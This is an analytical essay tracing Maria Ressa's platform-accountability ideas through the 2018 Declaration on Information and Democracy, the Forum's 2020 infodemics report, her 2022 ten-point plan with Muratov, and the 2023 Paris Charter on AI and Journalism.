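# Maria Ressa and the 2018 Commission on Information and Democracy

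## The 2018 Commission, its Declaration and Ressa's part in them

In September 2018 the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders convened the Information and Democracy Commission, a group of 25 public figures, to write principles for a public sphere that now runs largely on platforms. These are online services, such as social networks and search engines, that select and distribute what other people publish. On 5 November 2018 the Commission published the six-page International Declaration on Information and Democracy. The Declaration has no legal force, but governments based a non-binding agreement on it, the International Partnership for Information and Democracy, and civil society groups founded the Forum on Information and Democracy to put the Declaration into practice.

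Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who runs the news site Rappler, was one of the 25. She shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and became co-chair of the United Nations scientific panel on AI in 2026. Much of what she has asked of technology companies since 2018 resembles the Declaration. But she had been criticising Facebook in print for almost two years before the Commission first met, so the resemblance alone proves little about where her ideas came from.

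### Ressa and Facebook before the Commission

Ressa ran CNN's bureaus in Manila and Jakarta for nearly two decades, then headed news at the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN for six years. She later co-founded Rappler, whose website launched in 2012, according to WAN-IFRA (2018), the world association of news publishers.

Ressa was at first enthusiastic about social media. In *Maria Ressa*, an interview of 19 April 2018 published by the American documentary series Frontline, she recalled Rappler's staff touring universities and opening Facebook and Twitter accounts for students. Facebook at times supplied 70 to 75 per cent of the young site's traffic. Late in 2015 she put every Rappler story into Instant Articles, which hosted publishers' work on Facebook, but withdrew them within a few months because Rappler gained no readers.

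Her view changed during 2016, the year Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency. In a three-part series that SunStar's *Swimming with sharks* dates to 3 October 2016, she described how networks of fake accounts and automated programs were exploiting Facebook's curation algorithm, the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. The first part, Rappler's *Propaganda war*, opens with an example from the site's own traffic figures. The day after a bomb exploded in Davao City on 2 September, pages supporting Duterte began sharing a Rappler story from March about a man caught with a bomb at a Davao checkpoint. The story was accurate, but readers thought the arrest had just happened, which made the president's declaration of a "state of lawlessness" look prompt and justified. The story stayed in Rappler's top ten for more than 48 hours. The third part of the series traced 26 fake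 accounts whose network reached at least three million others.

Ressa proposed modest remedies in that first article, asking readers to understand what was happening and to work together to separate fact from fiction. She asked more of Facebook in private. She told Frontline that at the end of August 2016 she met three Facebook employees in Singapore, gave them spreadsheets of her findings and asked for the company's data in return. They said Facebook did not normally share it. After the series appeared, she received an average of 90 hate messages an hour over a weekend. The following year she told Harvard's Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, that 2016 was "the year Facebook broke democracy".

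By April 2018 Ressa thought the problem lay in how Facebook ranked posts. In her view, ranking them by engagement, meaning the reactions and shares they attract, substituted popularity for accuracy and made anger spread fastest. She wanted the company to change its algorithms and policies, remove fake accounts and accept the same accountability as publishers. Media literacy courses, some of which Rappler ran with Facebook, seemed to her to make users responsible for a problem the platform should fix. She was also wary of legislation, telling Frontline that it would follow if Facebook did nothing and "could be even worse".

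Her speech on receiving WAN-IFRA's Golden Pen of Freedom in June 2018 was harsher in tone but asked for much the same. GIJN's *Maria Ressa Accepts WAN-IFRA Golden Pen of Freedom Award* (2018) gives the text, in which she said Rappler was fighting "impunity on two fronts", the Duterte government and Facebook. She called American technology companies the new gatekeepers and asked them to move away from "technological colonialism". She also said Rappler was working with Facebook.

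By the summer of 2018 Ressa was already arguing that platforms must be held responsible for what they distribute and that their algorithms were the problem. She still expected Facebook to fix it, and did not ask for independent inspection or international rules in either the interview or the speech. The closest she came was requesting Facebook's data, which she did as a business partner and reporter asking a favour.

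### Two months of drafting

The Commission's co-chairs were Christophe Deloire, then secretary-general of Reporters Without Borders, and Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer and Nobel peace laureate. They explained their reasons in *Defending Democracy's Essence*, published by Project Syndicate. They wrote that oligarchs were buying media outlets, politicians were spreading lies on social media, and multinational technology companies had come to dictate the structure of the public sphere. They also argued that the older rules that kept journalism fairly honest depended on distinctions that had blurred, such as the one between news and advertising. Deloire and Ebadi promised a declaration within weeks and said they would seek governments' support for it.

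According to the *International Declaration on Information and Democracy*, the Information and Democracy Commission's release accompanying the text, the members met in Paris on 11 and 12 September, worked for nearly two months by video conference and email, and adopted the Declaration unanimously. They were of 18 nationalities and included the economists Amartya Sen and Joseph Stiglitz, the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa and the former UN human rights chief Navi Pillay. Several knew the debate over online platforms well, including Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar of the networked public sphere, and Eli Pariser, whose 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* argued against personalised feeds.

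Ressa is named in the alphabetical list of members, but the release does not attribute any clause to her or to anyone else, and she appears not to have published an account of her part in the drafting. Rappler's *International Declaration on Information and Democracy* reprints the release and adds nothing about the role of Ressa, its chief executive. The unanimous vote shows that she accepted the whole text, but not who proposed which parts. Benkler and Pariser were also in the group, so there is no reason to presume that the clauses on algorithms were hers.

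Later that November she accepted a journalism award in Washington from the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ). In her remarks she appealed to the conscience of social media companies, as she had in June. She complained that they had become the largest distributors of news yet "shy away from the responsibilities that come with that", and urged them to make the kind of hard business decisions that Rappler had made. ICFJ's report of her remarks contains no reference to the Commission.

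The members timed the Declaration's publication for the Paris Peace Forum, where they wanted governments to commit themselves. Twelve heads of state and government did so on 11 November. The text of the later Partnership, published by the French Foreign Ministry, cites both the leaders' statement and the Declaration.

### The principles

Kashmir Life's *International Declaration on Information and Democracy* reproduces the full text. The Declaration opens by calling the global space of information and communication "a common good of humankind", which humanity should manage through democratic institutions. On that view, whoever owns the servers does not have the final say over the rules of the space. The preamble accordingly calls for preventing dominant positions in producing, distributing or curating information, or for controlling them where prevention fails.

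The Declaration next sets out a right to information, which the Commission defined as the freedom to seek, receive and access *reliable* information. International human rights law already protected the freedom to seek and receive information of any quality. The Commission added that the information should be reliable, and tied this to elections, deliberation and other practices that go wrong when people cannot establish facts.

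Freedom of expression, by contrast, belongs to individuals. It covers criticism of any system of thought, and other people's beliefs or sensitivities are no ground for limiting it. The Information and Democracy Commission said in its release that it chose this wording because platforms and similar entities had benefited from free-speech arguments used to excuse them from accountability. On the Commission's reading, users have a right to post their opinions, but a company that decides how many million people will see a post is exercising power and therefore has obligations.

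Under the Declaration, every public or private body with influence over people or ideas must be transparent in proportion to that influence, within the limits of the public interest. Facebook, which Ressa estimated in April 2018 reached nearly 60 million Filipinos, would therefore have to be far more transparent than a neighbourhood blog.

### What platforms would have to do

Six clauses concern the entities that create the "means, architectures and norms" of communication, platforms above all.

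The accountability clause is the most general. It requires such entities to respect the principles that keep the space democratic and to answer for their effects in proportion to their impact, but the members did not specify to whom they must answer.

The Declaration requires platforms to be politically, ideologically and religiously neutral when they structure the information space. Their distribution and curation systems must also not favour the interests of whoever controls them, except in labelled advertising. For example, a search engine could sell a labelled slot at the top of the page, but it could not quietly promote stories that suited its owner.

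Under the heading of pluralism, the Declaration requires platforms to promote diverse ideas and media and to "favour serendipity", the chance of finding something one did not look for. Tools that sort information must also let users choose among alternative ways of sorting it. A social network would partly meet this requirement if it let people replace its engagement ranking with a chronological feed.

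The reliability clause obliges platforms to make reliable information more visible, using criteria of transparency, editorial independence, verification and journalistic ethics. It also calls for traceability, so that people can learn where an item came from and how it was produced and spread.

Then comes openness to inspection. Platforms must be predictable for the people they influence, resistant to manipulation and open to inspection, and the members listed five matters on which they must be transparent. Applied to the Facebook feed of a Filipino user in September 2016, with the events that Ressa described to Frontline, the list would have meant roughly this:

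- On curation algorithms, Facebook would have had to explain why a six-month-old story about a bomb climbed so high, and how much reach accounts gained by following one another, which was the trick behind the 26 fake accounts.
- On moderation, it would have had to disclose its rules and whether people or software applied them. Facebook took down a page calling for a student's death within 12 hours of Ressa's report, yet left attacks on journalists in place.
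- On sponsored content, it would have had to show who paid for which posts. This would have caught less than it seems to, because the paid trolls in Rappler's series took their money from political operators and Facebook may never have seen it.
- On personal data, it would have had to set out what it collected about the user.
- On agreements with governments, it would have had to publish any terms on which it worked with Duterte's team to stream the inauguration, an event that shut out the traditional press.

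The clause is specific about its subjects but vague about procedure. It doesn't name an inspector, set a penalty or specify whether an inspector sees the code, the internal test results or only a description. Two of its demands also conflict, because making a feed's ranking rules fully public makes the feed more predictable for honest users but easier for a troll network to exploit. One solution is to show the public the general rules and trusted examiners the details. The Declaration's closing call for an independent international group of experts with investigative powers suggests this approach, though the members did not make the connection.

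Under the sixth clause, platforms should comply by design, building these duties into their software from the outset as far as possible, and they must exercise due diligence. Ressa had made a similar complaint that April, when she compared Facebook to a builder who built a city without traffic lights. Building in safeguards from the start was a common idea in privacy law long before the Declaration or Ressa used it.

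### Who decides what is reliable?

The fullest published critique, *On the International Declaration on Information and Democracy, a word of caution*, came within days from the digital rights organisation Access Now. The organisation welcomed the Declaration's protection of journalists and its call for transparency over curation algorithms, but worried about what officials might do with the rest. It argued that opinion, satire and speculation are hard to verify, and that neither states nor companies should define journalistic ethics. It also warned that a rule making platforms favour reliable material may turn them into arbiters of truth, which would give still more power to the companies the Commission wanted to restrain.

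The Commission's text defines reliability by method. Information counts as reliable only when people gather, process and disseminate it freely, with a commitment to truth, a plurality of viewpoints and rational ways of establishing facts. Applying this definition means examining how a newsroom works, without having to rule on whether a given sentence is true. Even official statements fail to meet it if a ministry issues them under political orders, because they are not produced freely.

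The method test is better than a truth test, but it has two weaknesses. Somebody must still judge whether a newsroom verifies its stories, and the Declaration leaves platforms to build the mechanism, as Access Now feared. The test can also favour an accurate story that is being used to deceive. Rappler's March story about the Davao checkpoint came from a working newsroom and reported a real arrest, so a feed that favoured reliable publishers would have promoted it in September. The traceability requirement would have helped more in that case, because a prominent original date would have exposed the deception.

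Access Now also objected to a sentence that makes participants in public debate liable for content they "help to disseminate". Read broadly, those words could cover a company that merely hosts a website or registers its name. The members added that liability may rest only on restrictions that international standards on free expression allow, but a government that wanted a pretext could leave out that limit when quoting the sentence.

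A recent bill in the Philippines is an example of the danger, although no one has traced it to the Declaration. Bulatlat's *Swift dev’t of anti-disinformation bill alarms groups* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives approved House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, on 3 June 2026, and that the bill merged 16 earlier proposals. The vote was 286 to three. Cepeda (2026) reported in *Fake news bill in Philippines* that the lead author was House majority leader Sandro Marcos, the president's eldest son. People who knowingly create or finance false information with intent to cause public harm would face six to 12 years in prison. The bill exempts journalism, satire, academic work and criticism of the government, and Marcos has said that its authors "are not here to censor anyone".

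Critics doubt that the exemptions would protect people. Josalee Deinla, secretary-general of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, pointed out in CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can't mean giving the government a mandate* (2026) that most of them work as defences once an investigation has begun, when the accused has already paid for a lawyer and perhaps been detained. Cepeda wrote that a conviction needs actual knowledge of falsity, but Deinla read the bill as also covering reckless disregard for the truth. She also noted that platforms would face only warnings and administrative penalties, and that government agencies must correct their own false statements but face no penalty if they do not. The bill was still awaiting Senate approval on 2 September 2026.

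This is nearly the opposite of the Commission's design. The bill is concerned with whether a statement is false rather than with the method behind it, which is the Declaration's focus, and its heaviest penalties are for speakers.

Rappler opposes it and signed a statement of 23 July with dozens of other organisations. The statement, published by Bulatlat as *Getting the solution right* (2026), argues that government cannot be the final authority on the truth of claims about its own conduct. Several Rappler journalists also signed individually, but Ressa is not listed among them. The signatories asked Congress for independent audits of platforms and for transparency in recommendation systems and political advertising. These requests closely resemble the 2018 inspection clause, with an auditor added, but the statement does not cite the Declaration.

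### Neutral between what?

Access Now's other main question was what neutrality could mean for a system designed to rank content. A neutral search engine might collect pages without discrimination, apply the same rule to all of them, or return balanced results, and these aims can conflict. On a social network, users' own choices already bias the feed. Removing ranking does not guarantee a healthy outcome either. WhatsApp did not use an algorithm to rank messages, yet reports described misinformation spreading through it before Brazil's 2018 election. Access Now preferred to give users control, including the ability to adjust a feed's ranking or turn it off.

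The Commission had anticipated part of this. The reliability clause ends by stating that favouring reliable information "shall not be a violation" of political, ideological and religious neutrality. Together, the two clauses require a platform to be neutral between left and right, between faiths, and between its owner's interests and everyone else's, but allow it to favour a checked report over an invented one. Ressa had made a similar point to Frontline five months before the Commission met, saying that a platform that handles facts and lies alike has "made a choice". This is the closest match between her earlier words and the Declaration, but no document shows that she influenced the clause, although she was present when the Commission met.

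The definition is coherent, since a referee who penalises every foul by the same rule is neutral even if one team commits more of them, but in practice the losing side will not see it that way. In the Philippines in 2016, the invented stories in Rappler's series came largely from one political camp. A feed that favoured verified reporting would have reduced that camp's reach, and its leaders would have called this bias. The sentence in the Declaration gives a platform a principled reply, but the reply means little if nobody outside the company can check that the same rule applied to both sides. The neutrality clause therefore depends on the inspection clause, for which the members had not yet named an inspector.

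## The Forum on Information and Democracy and the 2020 report Ressa co-chaired

The Commission had demanded that platforms be open to inspection but had not said who should inspect them. The Partnership and the Forum both followed in 2019. In November 2020 the Forum published a long report on how inspection might work. Ressa co-chaired the report's steering committee.

### The Partnership and the Forum

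According to the chronology in the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Working Group on Infodemics Policy Framework* (2020), President Emmanuel Macron presented the initiative at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. Thirty states endorsed the Partnership that September, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. By November 2020 the Forum counted 38, although its printed list includes Norway twice. The Forum's *A global pact for democratic information spaces* now lists 57 states, including the United States and India but not the Philippines.

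Rappler's *How to solve information chaos online?* (2020) explained that states endorsing the Partnership promise that their laws and policies will foster access to reliable information and uphold free expression. The agreement is non-binding, so a government can sign it without passing any law, and no court can enforce it. India had already endorsed the Partnership when it was considering rules that would make messaging companies trace who first sent a message. In its 2020 report, the Forum called these rules "worrying legislation", along with bills in Brazil and the United States. Brazil and the United States have since joined the Partnership too.

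Eleven organisations, including Reporters Without Borders and CIVICUS, founded the Forum in November 2019, with Christophe Deloire as its chair. Its mandate includes investigating whether companies follow the Declaration, but as a private association it cannot make Facebook hand over documents. Deloire described its work more modestly as "the raw material for regulation".

### Five months in 2020

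The Forum announced its first working group in June 2020 in *Forum launches working group to combat infodemic, information chaos*. Covid-19 had brought what the World Health Organization called an infodemic, an overabundance of true and false information that makes reliable sources hard to find. The Forum chose Ressa, whom it introduced as a member of the Commission, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, to co-chair the steering committee.

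Five months later the group had turned more than 100 expert contributions into 250 recommendations, including 12 headline ones, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *250 recommendations on how to stop "infodemics"*. The report, *How to end infodemics* (2020), came out on 12 November.

A team of rapporteurs led by Delphine Halgand-Mishra wrote the 2020 report. They did not seek unanimity, and they warned readers not to treat the text as something the 17 committee members had negotiated and approved. Ressa had voted for every clause of the Declaration, but her name on this report shows that she led and backed the project, not that she agreed with all 250 proposals.

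The 2020 report's rapporteurs reprinted the Declaration, copied its rule that transparency should grow with power, and cited its inspection clause.

### Who would see what

The rapporteurs wanted governments to regulate transparency before content. They thought laws ordering platforms to take down posts were "far more dangerous" because a state could turn such laws into a system of censorship.

The rapporteurs' transparency rules would cover four things platforms do: moderating posts, ranking them, targeting users with paid material, and suggesting friends and groups. The rapporteurs called the last of these social influence building. Public debate had concentrated on moderation, but a company can decide what millions of people see without deleting anything.

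The Forum on Information and Democracy proposed three levels of access:

- Everyone would see the platform's rules, a searchable database of all advertisements, and a daily list of the posts that reached most people in each country.
- Regulators and vetted researchers, including some from civil society, would also see moderation records and documents explaining how each algorithm works and what it is meant to achieve.
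- Only regulators, and researchers they had approved, would see the most sensitive commercial and personal data, and only in limited circumstances such as an investigation.

The rapporteurs justified these levels by privacy and intellectual property. The arrangement also eases the Declaration's conflict between openness and resistance to manipulation.

Under the proposal, researchers would no longer depend on a company's goodwill to get data. Academics in Social Science One, a project with Facebook, had waited years for it. The regulator would set research priorities after a public consultation, and committees of academics would choose the projects. The platform would pay for a secure system to hold the data and could comment on a project but not block it. Ressa's own request to Facebook in 2016 had been unsuccessful. Under the proposed rules, a vetted organisation could have followed a set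 procedure and complained to the regulator.

The rapporteurs did not settle who would do the vetting or by what criteria, though they called the question centrally important. It matters most in countries like the Philippines under Duterte, where a regulator close to the government could reject Rappler. The rapporteurs wanted regulators to be independent of the executive, but their report could not guarantee this.

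Regulators and independent auditors would check what the companies disclosed. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to three or four per cent of its worldwide turnover. The rapporteurs noted that a $5 billion privacy fine in 2019 had barely affected Facebook, yet four per cent of its revenue that year, about $71 billion, would have been only $2.8 billion. Their other penalties might have worried the company more. It would have to display a banner announcing its breach, and its chief executive would sign the transparency reports and be personally liable. As a last resort, a state could close its market to the platform after a court decision.

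### A false post under the scheme

In July 2020, a video promoting an unproven Covid cure drew 20 million views on Facebook in less than a day. Suppose a similar video appeared in the Philippines with all the rapporteurs' proposals in force.

Under the report's proposed "circuit breaker", once a video passed a certain number of views, Facebook would stop recommending it and move it to the front of the queue for fact-checkers. People could still post the video and send it to each other. The rapporteurs did not say how many views should trip the breaker. The researchers Ellen Goodman and Karen Kornbluh borrowed the idea from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast.

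The fact-checkers find that the cure does not work, and Facebook shows a correction to everyone who saw the video. Avaaz, a campaign group, told the working group that such corrections can cut belief in false claims by nearly half. Facebook may remove the video only if it breaks the law or the company's published rules. It must tell the poster which rule the video broke, and the poster can appeal.

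By now there are copies on WhatsApp, which has no feed to pause and whose staff cannot read encrypted messages. The rapporteurs wanted to preserve that encryption, so the tools here are cruder. The law limits group sizes and how often people can forward a message, users must agree before receiving a group's messages, and forwarded messages carry a label. Anyone who receives the video can report it, which lets the company see it without weakening encryption for others. These measures would slow the video but might not stop it. A study the rapporteurs cited found that when WhatsApp users could forward a message to only five chats, 80 per cent of messages stopped spreading within two days, but the other 20 per cent still reached the whole network.

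Later, a university team asks how Facebook ranked the video in its first hours. Under the transparency rules, the regulator can punish Facebook for withholding the data, but not because the video was false. The rapporteurs also asked states to repeal laws that criminalise speech on vague grounds such as "false news". The Philippines' House Bill 9465 would instead criminalise speech on such grounds.

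The same tools would have helped with Rappler's old story about the Davao checkpoint. A circuit breaker responds to how widely a story spreads, whether or not it is true, and the rapporteurs also wanted platforms to show when an article first appeared.

### A building code for software

Christopher Wylie, a member of the steering committee, made the boldest proposals. He was the data scientist who had exposed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data. Wylie argued that platforms are engineered structures and should pass safety tests before the public uses them, as buildings do. He compared the people who build platforms to architects, who are not to blame for arson but are to blame if people die because a building has too few fire exits.

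The tests would need yes-or-no answers. One might check whether an algorithm's decisions disadvantage users because of their race or sex. Developers would try out recommendation algorithms in a simulated environment and look for ways to abuse new features before releasing them. A Digital Standards Enforcement Agency would write the standards, inspect companies and prosecute persistent offenders. A professional code would oblige software engineers to refuse dangerous work.

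This is a good approach to harms that engineers can measure, but misinformation is harder to measure. The rapporteurs suggested testing whether an algorithm favours it, which requires somebody to first sort a set of posts into true and false. The agency would then face the same dispute over who decides what is reliable. The rapporteurs asked states only to consider creating such an agency, and offered a feasibility study by the Forum. Even Rappler, whose chief executive had co-chaired the project, thought the agency "could be a contentious issue".

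The rapporteurs credited the building code to Wylie and quoted his 2019 book at length, although Ressa had used a similar image in April 2018, when she compared Facebook to a builder who put up a city without traffic lights. Rappler's contribution is easier to find in the pages on friction (features that slow sharing down), which open with a quotation from Rappler's technology editor, Gelo Gonzales.

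### Ressa's foreword

In the foreword, Ressa wrote as a target of online attacks, an editor, and the head of a business whose income technology was destroying. She said that Facebook was by then the world's largest distributor of news, and that lies "laced with anger and hate" spread faster on it than dull facts and created a false impression of consensus. She argued that truth depends on facts, trust depends on truth, and democracy depends on all three. Leaders who rose through such lies, she wrote, then used their legal powers to weaken institutions from within. She warned readers elsewhere that "our dystopian present is your future."

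Sinan Aral, another committee member, had co-written a 2018 study in *Science* that supported the claim about speed. It found that false stories spread faster and further than true ones on Twitter. The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, and it did not show that false stories win elections. Ressa's conclusion that viral lies lead to the death of democracy rests mostly on what she saw in the Philippines.

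Ressa's proposed solution had changed more than her view of the problem. In April 2018 she had been wary of legislation and wanted Facebook to fix itself. Now she wanted an end to the companies' "whack-a-mole approach" and praised the Partnership, comparing it to the institutions countries built after the Second World War. She took this position while the Philippine state was using the law against her. A Manila court convicted her of cyber libel in June 2020, the month the Forum announced the working group.

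The foreword shows that Ressa had adopted the Commission's approach, in which governments would agree on rules together, but not that the Commission changed her mind. Two more years of Facebook's failures may have been enough to persuade her. She repeated the appeal at the Partnership's first ministerial summit in September 2021, where, Rappler reported, she told governments, "Please, we need you to act now."

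### Objections

The rapporteurs wanted platforms to have the same kinds of duties to present diverse views as broadcasters in each country. Their example was a voluntary version of the American fairness doctrine, under which a platform might give every party equal free advertising before an election. Free-speech lawyers can object that the original doctrine rested on the scarcity of radio frequencies, and that platforms face no such scarcity. The US Supreme Court upheld the doctrine for broadcasters in 1969 but rejected a similar duty for newspapers in 1974. The rapporteurs could reply that their version was voluntary and added information without removing any.

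Copying each country's broadcasting rules is also risky where the government uses those rules against broadcasters. In July 2020, while the working group was meeting, a committee of the Philippine House refused a new licence to ABS-CBN, whose newsroom Ressa had once run. A government could use the rapporteurs' wording to ask for platform licences, though the rapporteurs were not proposing them.

Friction raises a different legal problem. Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform law at Stanford, argued in 2021 that American courts would treat limits on amplifying lawful speech much like limits on the speech itself. A circuit breaker that trips at the same number of views for everyone is fairly safe from this objection, but the review that follows is more exposed because reviewers have to judge what the post says.

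Closing a country's market to a platform punishes the company but also silences its users. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34, which the rapporteurs cited on other points, treats blanket bans on websites as incompatible with free expression. The rapporteurs answered that closure should be a last resort, used after formal notice and a court decision, and mainly against companies that ordinary enforcement cannot reach. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024 after the company defied its orders. The block led X to comply, and the service returned in October, but millions of Brazilians went without it for over five weeks.

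The proposals for messaging would restrict people who have done nothing wrong, including unions and opposition parties that organise in large groups. The rapporteurs replied that one-to-one conversations were outside their scope and that companies should not have to monitor messages. They also suggested that an international body "such as the Forum" might set the limits on groups and forwarding. That would be an odd role for a private association, since few of the people affected would have a say in its decisions.

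The 2020 report gave a fuller answer to Access Now's 2018 question about who decides which newsrooms are reliable. Under its proposal, platforms would give more prominence to outlets that met the Journalism Trust Initiative, a standard for how newsrooms work, and auditors could check the outlets' claims. Platforms could not demote an outlet for not taking part, but places at the top of a feed are limited, so promoting some outlets pushes others down. Reporters Without Borders had launched the standard, helped to found the Forum and contributed to this part of the report. The rapporteurs disclosed the connection, but a proposal this sensitive needed a more independent sponsor.

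### The Digital Services Act

In the Forum on Information and Democracy's announcement, Deloire named the European Union's planned Digital Services Act among the laws the report should guide. The European Commission proposed the Act about a month later, on 15 December 2020. It became law in 2022 and has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023.

| | The Forum's 2020 proposals | Digital Services Act |
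|---|---|---|
| Data for researchers | Access for vetted researchers, supervised by a regulator | Similar, for the largest platforms |
| Audits | By a regulator or an independent auditor | Independent audit every year, at the company's expense |
| Advertisements | Public database going back ten years | Public database, kept for a year after an advertisement last ran |
| Maximum fine | 3–4 per cent of worldwide turnover | 6 per cent |
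| Chief executive | Personally liable for transparency reports | No equivalent |
| New features | Safety tests set by a public agency | Company assesses the risks itself |

On transparency, the Act closely resembles the Forum's report, but the dates are evidence against direct borrowing. The European Commission had finished its public consultation on the Act in September 2020, and the rapporteurs cited a submission to it. They also relied on a 2019 report written for the French government, which was also available to officials in Brussels. No source appears to trace any provision of the Act to the Forum. The Act and the Forum's report most likely drew on the same European debate.

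Enforcement has been slow. The rules giving vetted researchers access to platforms' internal data took effect only in October 2025, almost five years after the Forum's report. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X's blue ticks misled users, its advertising database was inadequate and the company had obstructed researchers.

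In January 2026 the European Commission extended the Act's strictest duties to WhatsApp's public channels but not to private messages. The rapporteurs had also recognized that messaging apps mix public and private communication, but they would have regulated large private groups as well. In February the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling and other addictive features broke the Act. This finding is closer to Wylie's concern with design, but the regulator acted years after the features reached the public, whereas Wylie wanted tests before release.

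### The Forum after 2020

The Forum later turned to AI. Its February 2024 report, *AI as a Public Good*, called for democratic control of AI systems that shape public information and proposed a certification scheme for AI companies modelled on Fair Trade labels. Its Observatory then published *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* (Mansell, Durach and colleagues, 2025), a review of research.

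The Forum on Information and Democracy reported that in October 2025, at the Paris Peace Forum, 29 governments endorsed a Paris Declaration in defence of access to reliable information. About twice as many have endorsed the Partnership. The Forum on Information and Democracy has since examined what governments do about climate disinformation. In *Reclaiming the governance of information ecosystems for democracy, human rights and peace*, it found political will but limited action at national level.

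## The 2022 ten-point plan and the 2023 charter on AI in journalism

After the Forum's 2020 report, Ressa played a leading role in producing two more texts. In September 2022, she and Dmitry Muratov, the Russian newspaper editor who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with her, published a ten-point plan for governments to curb technology companies. In 2023, she chaired the committee that wrote the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, a set of principles for newsrooms. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) convened that committee but had no visible role in the ten-point plan.

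### From the Nobel lecture to the plan

Ressa had already made the plan's central demand in her *Nobel Lecture* in Oslo on 10 December 2021, when she called for "regulating and outlawing the surveillance economics that profit from hate and lies" (Ressa, 2021). She used the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" to describe how companies gather people's private experiences into databases, organise them with AI and sell them to the highest bidder. Rappler had explained the term earlier, in its summary of the Forum's 2020 report.

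She also argued that the public debate was wrongly focused on content moderation, which she placed "downstream" of the important choices, made by the people who programmed the algorithms of amplification. The Forum's rapporteurs had said much the same in 2020, but Ressa traced the problem further back, to how the companies earn their money. In the same lecture she mentioned that Rappler had just launched a new platform with help from the Google News Initiative. Google earned most of its revenue from advertising, so she was asking governments to outlaw much of the business that funded this help.

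Ressa and Muratov (2022), in *A 10-point plan to address our information crisis*, turned the lecture into demands, which they presented at the Nobel Peace Center in Oslo on 2 September 2022. The two laureates signed the plan, and the campaign network People vs Big Tech hosts it. Its text contains no reference to the Commission, the Forum or RSF. The ten demands have three addressees:

- **Democratic governments** should make technology companies carry out independent human rights assessments, publish them, and be transparent about everything from moderation to data processing. They should also pass strong data protection laws, condemn attacks on journalists and fund independent media under attack.
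- **The European Union** should enforce the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (its companion law on competition) strictly enough to change companies' business models. It should ban surveillance advertising, enforce its existing data protection law, and protect journalists in the planned European Media Freedom Act. It should also refuse special exemptions in technology and media laws, and challenge the companies' lobbying.
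- **The United Nations** should create a special envoy for the safety of journalists.

The demand for transparency covers most of what the Declaration had listed for inspection in 2018. Ressa and Muratov added demands for independent assessors and published findings. They also wanted companies to assess the risks in every country they planned to enter, with staff who knew its languages.

The ban on surveillance advertising has no counterpart in the Declaration's clauses on platforms. The Commission wanted platforms to disclose sponsored content and the personal data they collected, and it exempted labelled advertising from its neutrality rule. A company that tracked everybody and fully disclosed it could have met those requirements. Ressa and Muratov considered the business model itself unethical, because people who must either accept tracking or shut themselves out of modern life have not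 really consented. They called transparency and accountability rules "an essential first step".

Their demand for no exemptions is in some tension with the Declaration. They feared that special treatment for media would give governments that produce disinformation a "blank check", while the Commission wanted platforms to favour newsrooms with reliable methods. Better placement in a feed is a smaller privilege than immunity from moderation, but both require someone to decide who counts as a proper news outlet. The EU went against their demand in 2024 with the European Media Freedom Act, under which the largest platforms must usually give recognised media outlets 24 hours to respond before restricting their content.

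### Inspecting an algorithm or banning the business behind it

Inspecting an algorithm shows what it does but doesn't change what its owner gains from running it, as a ban on the business model would. If an inspector finds that a platform ranks posts by how long each is likely to hold a user's attention, as it told the public it would, the company has broken no transparency rule. It can publish the inspector's findings and leave the feed unchanged, since posts that anger users still make it money.

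Some invented figures show what a ban on tracking might add. Suppose this feed keeps the average user online for 60 minutes a day, and a calmer feed would keep them for 50. If advertisers pay two cents a minute to reach tracked users, switching to the calmer feed costs the company 20 cents per user per day. With tracking banned, advertisers might pay only one cent a minute for advertisements matched to the page instead of the person, and the switch would cost 10 cents. The ban would halve the financial incentive to keep people angry but not remove it, because any business that sells attention has a reason to seek more of it, as commercial broadcasters did long before anyone could track viewers.

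A ban also depends on inspection, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has stopped using personal data to choose advertisements unless they can examine its systems. The Commission's remedy is therefore still necessary under the plan, though Ressa and Muratov were right that it isn't sufficient.

The main objection to a ban is its cost to small businesses and to news sites that live on targeted advertising. Some evidence weakens this objection. Wired reported in 2020 that the Dutch public broadcaster NPO stopped tracking visitors for advertising that January. Its digital advertising revenue was 62 per cent higher than a year earlier in January and 79 per cent higher in February. But NPO is a large broadcaster that advertisers already know, and a small site might do worse. The EU has so far adopted only a partial ban. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to target ads at minors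 using profiles of them, or at anyone using sensitive data such as their health or religion.

### Writing the Paris Charter

RSF began work on the charter in the summer of 2023. The committee had 21 members from 13 countries when WAN-IFRA (2023) joined the project in July, and 32 members from 20 countries by 10 November. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' union, who represented the European Federation of Journalists (2023). RSF and 16 partner organisations published the charter in Paris on 10 November. They presented it at the Paris Peace Forum, where the Commission had sought governments' support five years earlier.

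The preamble to the 2023 charter repeats the definition of the right to information from the Commission's Declaration and cites the Partnership as part of that right's legal basis. This overstates the Partnership's weight, since it is not binding. Deloire, who had co-chaired the Commission, was running both RSF and the Forum at the time. Ressa chaired the charter's committee, but no published account appears to credit her with particular clauses.

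The Belarusian Association of Journalists reproduced the text in BAJ's *A charter on the use of artificial intelligence was created in Paris*. Its ten principles are, in brief:

1. Journalistic ethics guide the choice and use of technology.
2. Humans make the decisions. Editors define what each AI system is for and can switch it off at any time.
3. AI systems undergo independent evaluation before newsrooms use them.
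4. Outlets answer for everything they publish, whether or not AI helped.
5. Outlets disclose any use of AI that significantly affects their journalism, and keep a public record of their AI systems.
6. Outlets use tools that show where content came from and what has changed since.
7. Outlets separate authentic material from synthetic, and avoid AI images that pass for recordings of real events or people.
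8. Personalised recommendations preserve the diversity and integrity of information.
9. Journalists and media outlets take part in governing AI.
10. AI companies credit and pay for the journalism they use, and keep a detailed record of it.

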